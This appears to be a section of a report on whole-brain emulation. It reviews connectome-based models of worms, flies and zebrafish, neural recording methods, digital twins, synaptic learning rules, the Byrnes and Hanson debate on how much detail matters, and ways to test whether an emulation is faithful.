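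The hard part is finding the parameter values. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the roundworm, represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons with segments under 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its makers could check their single-cell models against electrical recordings for only five neurons. The makers assigned values to the other neurons by grouping cells with similar functions, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards food, but with so many adjustable values, a good match is weak evidence that any particular value is right.

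### One set of values for every fly neuron

Shiu and colleagues went to the other extreme and gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the FlyWire map the same threshold, time constants and resting voltage. The cells differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, and the team treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all others, including dopamine and serotonin, as excitatory.

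They tuned only one value, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. No neurons in the model fire without outside input, so in each experiment they activate a chosen group and see which other neurons respond.

The team tested two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae. Sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of cell in the feeding region one at a time, first in the model and then in living flies, where they used light-sensitive proteins. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make flies extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted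 that the other 95 would have no such effect, but 4 of them also made flies extend it.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both results. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect that both would. This is apparently because three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's input. Imaging in flies agreed with the prediction.

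Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. That figure is somewhat inflated by the test of 106 cell types. Most of them have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87% on that test. Excluding that test, the model's accuracy was 84%.

The model's failures show what it is missing. In real flies, activating an inhibitory cell type named Phantom triggers feeding, probably because it silences another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the motor circuit back. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so Phantom has no effect. A cell type named Usnea is essential for feeding in flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides reduced feeding just as silencing the cells did, which suggests that Usnea works partly through chemicals that wiring maps don't record. The model is also sensitive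 to whether connections are labelled excitatory or inhibitory. Treating glutamate as excitatory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding and raised the false positive rate in the 106-type test from 1% to 16%.

The model covers about 91% of the fly's brain cells, which meets the threshold for a whole brain in the full 2025 report but not the stricter one on the report's website. The model also fails the requirement to represent different cell types, because all its neurons have the same properties. Its connections never change, so even a perfected version would be a frozen emulation.

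### The same values in a different fly

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) gave the approach a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a connectome from a different female fly, with 172,433 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, and kept all of Shiu's values. They defined success in advance for 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour.

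Seven tests passed, including the effects of sugar and bitter tastes and the detection of looming objects. Four failed, and four worked only under special conditions or in ways the model could not fully show. The escape jump was in this last group. The neuron that triggers it has only 13 ordinary synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neuron, and in the model its spikes had no effect there. In a real fly, gap junctions carry the signal. To stand in for them, the team added a connection by hand, equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side, and the motor neuron then responded. Two of the seven passes were only partial. The steering neurons sent more drive to the legs on the correct side, but when the team connected the network to a simulated body, this turned the fly the wrong way.

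The one constant Shiu tuned on the original connectome did not transfer well to the new one either. In the new map, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second did not activate MN9, and at 200 times a second they produced only about two MN9 spikes a second. Water-sensing neurons, which had worked in the original model, failed in the new one. This is either because the two flies differ or because the two maps count synapses differently.

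The worst errors were in the smell circuit. In a real fly, a given smell activates about 5–10% of Kenyon cells, the neurons that store memories of odours. In the model, any smell activated 68% of them, and they kept firing after it had gone. Excitation was circulating in a loop between two groups of neurons earlier in the circuit. Minnick and colleagues obtained realistic activity by cutting the output of one class of cells to 15% of its original strength. The transmitter software had also labelled a large neuron as excitatory, when in real flies it inhibits the Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse.

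Feeding and escape depend on fairly short paths from senses to muscles, where a rough estimate of each connection is often good enough. But in a loop, the network's errors feed back into it. The cortex and hippocampus, the regions an AI engineer would most want to copy, are full of loops, so the method's successes with taste and touch in the fly are a poor guide to how well it would work there.

### Fitting the missing values to a task

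If modellers know what a circuit is for, they can search for values that make it do that job. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Its model combines partial wiring maps into a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1.5 million connections. The model's neurons are again simple, but they do not spike, because many real neurons early in the fly's visual system don't either.

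The team assumed that all neurons of a type share the same resting voltage and time constant, and that all connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million if they had known nothing about the wiring. They then trained the model like an ordinary artificial neural network, feeding it clips from an animated film and using gradient descent to adjust the 734 values until its estimates of the direction and speed of movement at each point in the picture improved. A small additional network converted the neurons' activity into these estimates, but it received only one instant of activity at a time and so couldn't have detected motion by itself.

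The team used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could compare the result with 26 published studies of real fly neurons. Some of these neurons respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets dimmer. Across the ten best of 50 trained models, the typical prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had measured. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons in the fly that first detect the direction of movement.

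Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the correct wiring and random values got most of the light and dark preferences right but predicted direction poorly. Trained models that had only the average connections between cell types predicted neural activity poorly. Models that lumped all excitatory types together, and all inhibitory types together, did about as badly as those with random values, which suggests that a model needs diverse cell types.

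Modellers can train a model on a circuit's task only if they know what that task is. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, proposed from wiring alone that six other cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes, but this still needs checking in living flies. For most of the mammalian cortex, nobody could specify a training task with much confidence. The method also fits poorly with the 2008 roadmap's claim that copying a brain requires no understanding of what its circuits do, since here the modellers used their understanding in place of missing measurements.

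Knowing the task may not be enough either. When Lappalainen and colleagues examined T4c, a neuron that responds to upward movement in real flies, their 50 models fell into three groups. T4c preferred upward movement in one group, preferred downward movement in another, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. Two of the three groups therefore got T4c's preference wrong, even though all the models had the same wiring and the groups performed almost equally well. A single recording of T4c would be enough to identify the correct group. It would also determine how two types of neuron that inhibit T4c behave, because their preferences were reversed in the downward group.

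### How much of a brain anyone has recorded

Modellers estimate the values that wiring and tasks don't determine by fitting the model to some recordings of neurons, then test it on the rest. Watching a brain is often not enough, because two neurons may fire together whether one drives the other or a third drives both. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experimenters to activate neurons one by one and measure what happens elsewhere. Researchers have done this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the roundworm's head and found that signals often travelled along routes the wiring did not predict, largely through chemicals released outside synapses.

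Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. The glow rises and fades slowly, and microscopes typically scan a large volume only 1 to 30 times a second, so individual spikes usually blur together. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all neurons | Method |
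|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 150 | 50% | Calcium, 1.7 scans a second |
| Fruit fly | tens of thousands | well under half | Calcium |
| Larval zebrafish | 70,000–80,000 | 70–90% | Calcium, about 1 scan a second |
| Larval zebrafish | up to 19,000 | about 25% | Voltage, 200 scans a second |
| Mouse | about 1 million, in the cortex | about 1% | Calcium |

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain cell by cell, according to *ZAPBench* (2025), a dataset and benchmark built on such a recording. The fish is transparent for its first week or two, so light reaches the deepest parts of its brain. Until about day 15 it absorbs oxygen through its skin, so researchers can hold it in gel for hours, awake and undrugged, while it tries to swim through a virtual scene. Its neurons also spike much as a mammal's do, unlike most of the worm's.

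The ZAPBench recording covers two hours of a fish's brain activity during nine kinds of visual test. The Harvard, Janelia and Google project is mapping the same fish's wiring. When the map is complete, modellers will for the first time have both the activity and the connections of a whole vertebrate brain from one individual.

Voltage imaging could supply the missing speed because it uses proteins whose brightness directly follows a neuron's voltage. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026) point out in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* that it is the only practical way to record spikes from many neurons at once in a larval zebrafish, which is too small for large numbers of electrodes. For *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a microscope that refocuses with a mirror weighing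 a hundredth of a gram and scans most of the brain 200 times a second. After discarding cells whose signals were spoiled by blood flow, they had usable recordings from 12,935 to 19,039 neurons in each of four fish.

The brain of a days-old zebrafish larva changes noticeably within days or even hours, which makes it hard to combine data from different fish. One alternative is *Danionella*, a tiny relative of the zebrafish that has no bone above its brain, so the brain stays visible in adulthood. Bahramani (2026), in *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*, reports that Janelia is developing a research platform around it. Hamilton (2026), in *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, describes this as a change of direction for a centre known for its fly research. With *Danionella*, modellers could hope to record the whole brain of an adult vertebrate, with adult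 behaviour.

### Predicting function from structure

None of this would work in a mouse, whose brain is too large and opaque. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, flies and fish, and collecting wiring, molecular labels, recordings and responses to stimulation from the same individual animals. Researchers would use these data to build a model that predicts a neuron or synapse's behaviour from its appearance, then apply it to a mouse connectome, for which they would have few recordings.

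The size of a synapse predicts its strength for at least one kind of connection in a mammal. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex and measured how strongly a spike in one affected the other. They then found the synapses between the same two cells with an electron microscope. Strength increased roughly linearly with size. If this holds for other cells and regions, modellers could estimate the strength of a connection from the size of its synapses instead of using a crude count of them.

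An experiment by Lappalainen and colleagues on artificial networks suggests that better estimates of connection strength would help a great deal. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each one as a brain with a known connectome, and tried to recover its neurons' activity by training a copy with the same wiring. The median correlation between activity in the copy and the original was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of their possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. Once they added noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. These were small networks without loops, so the figures for a real brain could be much lower.

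Some evidence also comes from a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish. A team led by Ashwin Vishwanathan mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and built a simple model of the circuit that holds the eyes steady. They based the connection strengths on synapse counts, and the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

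Carrying rules from one species to another is riskier. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in vertebrate brains, but Shiu's fly model works only if glutamate is mostly inhibitory, so a rule learned from flies could give the wrong sign for most of the synapses in a mouse's cortex. Fish should be a better guide. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) also notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the circuits do, while in the mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning. Small errors in the estimated synapse strengths could therefore erase what a particular mouse had learned. That would defeat an attempt to preserve that mouse, but it might not matter to an engineer if the copied circuits were still stable and could learn again.

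### Digital twins and lo-fi emulation

Other researchers ignore the wiring and train a network directly on recordings of neural activity. Their digital twins usually have two parts. A large shared network, called the core, turns a video into a set of visual features, and no part of it has to correspond to a real cell. For each recorded neuron, a small "readout" then selects a position in the picture and a weighting of the features, and predicts how active the neuron will be.

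*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (*Nature*, 2025) describes the leading example, a model of mouse visual cortex trained on the responses of mice to natural videos. It then predicted responses to still images and noise patterns, which are quite unlike those videos. With only a little data from a new mouse, the model's core also gave better predictions than a core trained on that mouse alone.

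The same model now helps researchers who do study wiring. The MICrONS project recorded more than 75,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of cortex it mapped, according to *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. With a twin of that mouse, researchers can use a compact code to describe what each neuron responds to, then compare the code with the cell's shape and connections. The plan for mammals requires this kind of paired data on structure and function. In 2026 another team extended the approach beyond the cortex in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, which models signals travelling from the eye to a visual centre in the midbrain.

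Researchers can show a twin far more pictures than they could show a real mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports screening more than a million images per neuron, but lists its reliance on predicted rather than measured responses as its main limitation. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the twin tended to place the spot that a neuron responds to closer to the centre of the screen than standard measurements did, although most of the neuron's other properties matched experiments well.

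A twin is a simulation rather than an emulation, so nobody can remove a synapse from it to see what happens. Its predictions also become less reliable as conditions differ more from those in the recordings. Twins need a lot of data, too. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict the worm's brain activity about 14 seconds ahead (20 steps of 0.7 seconds). Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes, or 180 steps, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In zebrafish, training a network on two other fish first did not improve its predictions for the ZAPBench fish, so the easy transfer between mice may not hold for other species.

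Some researchers would go further and skip most of the neurons as well. In a "lo-fi" emulation, they would record everything a mouse senses and does for as long as possible, perhaps along with some brain activity, and train a network to produce the same actions from the same sensations. The equipment would be far cheaper than a building full of electron microscopes, and progress in machine learning would improve the result automatically.

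Many different networks could fit the same record, which is also the objection that Zanichelli and colleagues raise against a language model trained on a diary. A mouse in a cage also spends most of its life doing a few familiar things. Mineault describes a small example of the problem in a video of a virtual fly playing a rhythm game. The maker acknowledged that the system had overlearned one song and couldn't play others. For a lo-fi mouse to acquire a mouse's ability to learn, the recordings would need to contain many examples of mice learning unfamiliar things, but the longest existing recordings of brain activity in any species cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

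## Modelling learning and slow chemical change

A frozen emulation of a mouse might flinch from a cat and find its way round a cage the original mouse knew, but it could never learn the layout of a new one.

The threshold question depends mostly on whether modellers can add working learning rules. The middle and weak versions of the claim rely largely on these rules, and even the strong version needs them, because a mouse emulation that cannot learn is incomplete.

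Systems with fixed connection strengths can still be useful. A language model's strengths usually stay the same while people use it, yet it can pick up a new task from the text it is given. Its developers had to train it first, though, using their own learning rule. The strengths in a mouse emulation with fixed strengths would come from evolution and one mouse's life, and its makers would have no biological rule for training it further.

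### From milliseconds to weeks

| Process | Timescale | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term facilitation and depression | milliseconds to seconds | how much neurotransmitter each spike releases |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | minutes to days or longer | the strength of a synapse |
| Growth and loss of synapses | days to weeks | the wiring itself |
| Gene expression | under an hour to permanent | which proteins a cell makes |
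| Hormones and sleep | minutes to days | how readily the other changes happen |

Short-term changes are the easiest to model. A synapse that fires repeatedly runs low on neurotransmitter, so each spike has less effect. At other synapses, the first few spikes make later ones more effective. The standard model, named after Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, gives each synapse a pool of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time. If each spike uses 40% of what is left, the first uses 40% of a full pool, and a second that arrives before any refill uses only 24%. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such models fit recordings well despite their simplicity. The effects fade within seconds, so a modeller can include them in an emulation that leaves out longer-term changes.

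Long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse, is the best-studied candidate for how brains store memories. The opposite, a lasting weakening, is called long-term depression. The effect of potentiation depends on the surrounding circuit. The review *Long-term potentiation* reports growing evidence that synaptic plasticity helps one part of the hippocampus tell similar patterns apart, another learn sequences and a third link events to places. An engineer who copied the learning rule without the circuit might therefore lose much of its usefulness.

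Learning also changes which synapses exist. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's dendrites (its input branches). Early in learning, about a third of new spines appear in clusters, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*. Inhibitory synapses change too. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* describes tracking them in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. Fear training rearranged those on dendrites and stabilised those at the start of the axon, where spikes begin. A model that learns as a mouse does would need rules for where synapses appear and disappear.

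The neurons themselves also change. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* reports that when synapses in the hippocampus strengthen, the dendrite around them also becomes more excitable, and that changes in ion channels are among the causes. Many receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel directly. These reactions can switch genes on or off and even alter the cell's learning rules. So the equation for a neuron's fast dynamics, which modellers usually treat as fixed, would have to change with experience.

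Some of these changes last for hours and affect what the animal learns next. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on mice that explored two unfamiliar enclosures. If the visits were five hours apart, mice that later received a shock in one enclosure also feared the other. The two visits had activated overlapping groups of neurons, and often the same stretches of dendrite. With seven days between visits there was much less overlap, and mice do not link enclosures they explore that far apart. When the researchers used light to reactivate the neurons from the first visit a day later, the mice linked two enclosures they had explored two days apart. A model without this hours-long trace would store the two memories separately.

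Hormones and sleep act on the whole brain. Sleep loss impairs memory consolidation, and stress hormones affect which memories last. Neuropeptides also act slowly, because the brain has specific mechanisms for clearing ordinary neurotransmitters but not neuropeptides.

### How long a frozen emulation would stay accurate

No one has built a faithful frozen emulation, so nobody has measured how long one would behave plausibly. The 2026 memo that separated scanning from functionalization offers a guess of seconds or minutes. The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient with epilepsy, suggests something similar. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of both his hippocampi. Molaison could still hold a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. He could also still learn some new movements, which a frozen emulation could not.

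The time limit depends on the task. A frozen mouse would keep its old memories and might run a familiar maze correctly every time. It would fail once a task required it to remember a new event for longer than its ongoing neural activity could preserve it. Its makers could reset it every minute and use it indefinitely for short tasks, such as recognising an object.

A frozen copy of a brain, without learning or slow chemical change, would probably match the original animal neuron by neuron for days at most, even if nothing new happened to the animal. When Sehgal and colleagues returned mice to the same enclosure after seven days, a substantially different set of neurons responded to it. The living brain had reorganised the memory, which a frozen copy would have kept in its original form.

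### The spike-timing rule

The best-known rule for long-term change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and so may have helped to make it fire. It weakens if the order is reversed. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike, the change in strength is:

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ), if Δt is positive

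Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ), if Δt is negative

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. Suppose A₊ is 1% of the synapse's starting strength, A₋ is 1.2% and τ is 20 milliseconds.

| When the receiving neuron fires | Change in strength |
|---|---|
| 10 ms after the sender | +0.61% |
| 40 ms after | +0.14% |
| 10 ms before | −0.73% |
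| 5 hours after | 0 |

Sixty pairings like the one in the first row would make the synapse about 36% stronger. Repeated strengthening can continue unchecked, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more often, which strengthens the synapse again. Modellers therefore limit synaptic strength or add a process that pulls it back towards normal.

The rule can predict the wrong result when neurons fire quickly. Suppose both neurons fire 50 times a second, with the receiver always 10 milliseconds behind. Each of the sender's spikes then comes 10 milliseconds before one of the receiver's spikes and 10 milliseconds after another. The two changes nearly cancel, leaving a net change of −0.12%, so the rule predicts that the synapse will slowly weaken. But rapid firing is the standard laboratory method for strengthening synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe more advanced rules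 for such cases, which count groups of several spikes or track the calcium entering the cell.

A single neuron may also use more than one rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed synapses on pyramidal neurons in the cortex of living mice. On the basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body, synapses strengthened when they were active at the same time as the neuron's own spikes, roughly in line with the timing rule. On the apical dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface, synapses strengthened when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. Preventing the neurons from spiking reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but had no effect on the apical dendrites. A point neuron cannot represent this difference unless the modeller labels each synapse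 with its position.

### Byrnes's case that the details are too strange

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI and its safety, doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding how it works. As evidence, he cites cells that do not behave as a modeller would expect.

When a mother suckles her young, the neurons that release oxytocin fire a burst together every few minutes, which sends a pulse of the hormone into the blood and makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how the cells produce it. In the model they published in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and these chemicals drift through the tissue to neighbouring cells. A wiring map would not show this chemical signalling. The cells were also unusually easy to reach,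 and the researchers knew what the finished model had to do. The makers of an emulation would often lack both advantages.

An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it, but no aversion forms if the sickness comes days later. Byrnes points to a 2015 study of the insular cortex, an area involved in taste, which found two chemical processes that may explain this timing. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the results baffling. The spike-timing rule gives zero change over a gap of hours.

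His third example is the synaptic triad, a structure in the thalamus in which three neurons meet instead of the usual two and one of them sends its signal from a dendrite. Emulating a brain without understanding it looks attractive if the brain has only a few kinds of parts arranged in a great many circuits, because describing the parts is then easier than working out the circuits. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many kinds of parts as circuits. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand functional circuits, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. If he is right, copying the strange parts without understanding the circuits saves no work.

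An AI engineer could leave out milk release and taste aversion. Byrnes accepts that neither matters much in itself but thinks they belong to a wider class. For example, he suggests that people find an idea easier to use if they last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday. The linked enclosures in Sehgal's experiment are good evidence that the cortex keeps traces on that timescale.

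The oxytocin example also supports the other side, because the 2008 model is built from the bottom up and works. Once the researchers had the right parts, the model produced the bursts, as the 2008 roadmap says it should. The example shows that finding the parts can take decades, but it does not show that the approach fails.

### Hanson's case that most details do not matter

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that brains must be insensitive to most of their own physical detail. A signal processor has to keep a reliable relation between certain inputs and outputs. It has vastly more physical properties than the few that carry the signal, and it would not work if those other properties could easily disturb the signal. Evolution should therefore have shielded the brain's signals from most of what else goes on in its cells. Hanson thinks weather is a poor guide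 to how hard brains are to model, because it does not function as a signal processor and has no such shielding.

Hanson cites the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which do most of what an ear does without simulating its tissue. People also keep functioning after a knock on the head, or on drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. Since Hanson is interested in emulations that could replace human workers, a copy that performed like a person on mild drugs would be good enough.

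The journalist Timothy Lee (2011) argues in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that the ear is a poor comparison, because engineers already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals, as a microphone does, before anyone built an artificial ear. They knew what the device had to do, but nobody knows this about most brain circuits. Hanson answered that modellers need only a decent signal-processing model of each cell type, and that they already have some of these models.

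Lee also gave protein folding as an example of a natural system whose parts scientists understand but whose behaviour computers could not predict. That example is now outdated, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. It did this mostly by learning from known structures instead of simulating how the chain folds. Software can therefore learn to predict the outcome of some processes that are hard to simulate. But AlphaFold had well over 100,000 solved structures to learn from, and neuroscientists have no comparable collection for synapses.

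Evolution does not always produce the shielding Hanson expects. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit relied on physical quirks of that chip and needed some components that had no apparent connection to the output. But selection for robustness should be much stronger in brains, because a brain design has to work in every animal that inherits it, through illness, hunger and ageing, while Thompson's circuit had to work on only one chip.

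Hanson is therefore probably right that most physical detail is irrelevant. But the argument doesn't identify which details are relevant, and Hanson concedes that nobody knows how many there are. In the taste example, the state of a few proteins inside a cell seems to carry the signal, even though it looks like a detail a modeller could ignore.

Hanson's evidence is also mostly about fast dynamics. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, may walk and talk fairly normally but remember little of it the next day. A brain can thus keep working through a chemical disturbance that badly impairs its learning. An emulation with similar errors could pass a short test of behaviour and still be useless to someone who needed it to learn.

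### Fly models that learn

Modellers have begun adding learning rules to whole-brain connectome models, starting with how flies learn about smells. In a living fly, a smell activates Kenyon cells, which send signals to output neurons that make the fly approach or avoid the smell. If the smell comes with punishment, dopamine weakens the connections from those Kenyon cells to the output neurons that drive approach.

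Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added this process to Shiu's model. Only 18,674 connections could change, and after each pairing of smell and punishment each of the affected ones changed by:

Δw = −η × e × d × w₀

Here e is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, w₀ is the connection's original strength and η is a constant, 0.000005. If the Kenyon cell fired 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons fired 100 times a second, the connection would lose 1% of its original strength per trial. This rule is very different from spike-timing-dependent plasticity because it doesn't depend on whether the receiving neuron fires.

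After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished smell had fallen from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while responses to two other smells changed little. Asis then punished a second smell. The model learned it 85.5% as strongly as an untrained model did and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first.

When connections could only weaken, a simulated fly that had learned to slow down near a smell never fully recovered its speed. Asis then tried a rule under which dopamine arriving before the smell strengthens connections, and the fly unlearned and relearned in all four cycles.

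Much of this depended on manual adjustments. The connectome model has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered punishment by activating 12 dopamine neurons directly. All smells initially produced nearly the same response. To separate them, Asis had to reverse the effect of 44 neurons and multiply the strength of the connections to the Kenyon cells by eight. Multiplying by six instead cut learning of the second smell to about a quarter. Asis could not test learning from reward, because sugar activated none of the model's 307 reward-related dopamine neurons. Asis also left out connections of fewer than five synapses. In a run that included them, training on the second smell no longer sped up the loss of the first memory.

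So adding one well-studied rule in the right place can make a frozen fly model learn something. Neuroscientists had spent decades identifying the rule and where it applies, which fits Byrnes's view better than the idea of copying a brain without understanding it. Asis lists four other public software projects from 2026 that add learning to fly connectome models, but none has been written up as a study.

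The alternative is to keep the wiring and use a learning rule from AI. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, started from the male fly's map, which has 25.6 million connections between neurons. They discarded the synapse counts, gave every connection a new starting strength and trained the network by standard machine learning. It correctly answered 93% of unfamiliar addition problems, with sums up to 100. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number into and out of each neuron, the resulting networks averaged 68%. The fly's wiring also helped in a simple language task.

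Cho and colleagues note that evidence from other studies is mixed, and that random wiring has sometimes worked as well. Their result suggests that a connectome can be a useful starting point for an artificial network even without the animal's learning rules. But the result doesn't show how a fly learns, because training replaced whatever the fly's connection strengths had encoded, and the network's connections were fixed again afterward.

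### What it would cost to measure the rules

To discover a learning rule, researchers need to see the same synapse before and after it changes. Electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they give only one snapshot per brain. Experimenters can record repeatedly from brain slices, but slices lack natural activity, and following a change for hours or days is hard. Two-photon microscopes can track spines in a living mouse for weeks, but only in a small sample of labelled cells and with much less molecular detail than dead tissue provides.

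The 2026 memo suggests getting round this by brute force. Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, stimulate each well in a chosen way, wait, then preserve the cells and measure their molecules. Each well gives one moment in time, but many wells stopped at different moments would together reveal the course of a change. At $30–100 per measurement, with equipment on top, a one-year campaign might cost:

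| Measurements | Microscopes | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

These are the memo's rough figures, produced with help from an AI model. The largest uncertainty is how many measurements modellers would need. The memo suggests that a million might be enough if each type of neuron has its own rule that researchers can study separately, but that 100 million or more might be needed if the rules depend heavily on context. If there were 5,000 types, a million measurements would allow 200 for each, enough to test every combination of ten patterns of stimulation, four chemical conditions and five time points, with no repeats. Adding two more variables with ten settings each would raise the total to 100 million.

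Measuring the learning rules could cost from less than the most optimistic estimates for a mouse wiring map to many times more. But researchers might have to do most of this work only once per species, because animals of the same species probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

Computer simulation could replace some of the experiments, and it shows every moment of a change, but it is currently far more expensive. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical process in a single spine took about 2,400 hours of processor time, and a full virtual measurement would cost an estimated $20,000 to $2 million, according to the memo.

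Neurons in a dish may also be the wrong thing to measure. The rule differences Wright and colleagues found, and the five-hour window in Sehgal's mice, appeared in intact brains while the animals were learning. Cultured cells have no behaviour to learn from, do not sleep, and receive only the hormones a technician adds. Researchers would still have to check any rules they found in dishes against living animals. Of the candidates, only the fly and the larval zebrafish have brains small enough to check thoroughly and learn enough to make the check worthwhile.

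## Testing whether an emulation is faithful

The threshold question assumes a reliable emulation, but researchers have no agreed test of reliability. Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on brain wiring diagrams, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main challenges. Their five requirements for a minimal brain emulation cover what goes into a model but don't set a standard for how well its predictions must match a real brain.

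### Four kinds of comparison

The most direct comparison is with recordings of neurons. Modellers fit the model to part of a recording and score its predictions on the rest. The team that trained networks on recordings from 284 worms used the first half of each recording for training and the second half for testing. Such scores are easy to misread. Calcium signals change slowly, so a program that always predicts "no change" scores well for the next second or so. Digital twins can also score well without copying any wiring. And two recordings of the same animal never match exactly, so nobody should expect a model to predict a recording perfectly.

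A stricter test is whether a model predicts the effects of intervening in the brain. Suppose two models fit the same recordings, but neuron A excites neuron B in the first, while a third neuron excites both in the second. If an experimenter silences A, only the first model predicts that B will stop firing. Most of the predictions that Shiu's team checked in living flies were about interventions of this kind. Experimenters can try only a small sample of the possible interventions, since a fly brain of 140,000 neurons contains nearly ten billion pairs that someone could silence together. We should therefore trust a model only if it also predicts the results of interventions its makers did not choose.

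Behaviour is the easiest thing to film but also the easiest to fake, because a list of stored responses can reproduce what an animal does in familiar conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore reserve the top of their scale for emulations that reproduce behaviour in conditions that weren't used to build them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the *Preserving Hope* blog, sets a similar standard. The copy should run indefinitely, respond to novel situations as the original would have, and let neuroscientists do experiments whose results also hold for real flies. Because animals don't always behave the same way in the same situation, the fair comparison is statistical. An emulated mouse in an unfamiliar maze should make each choice about as often as real mice do.

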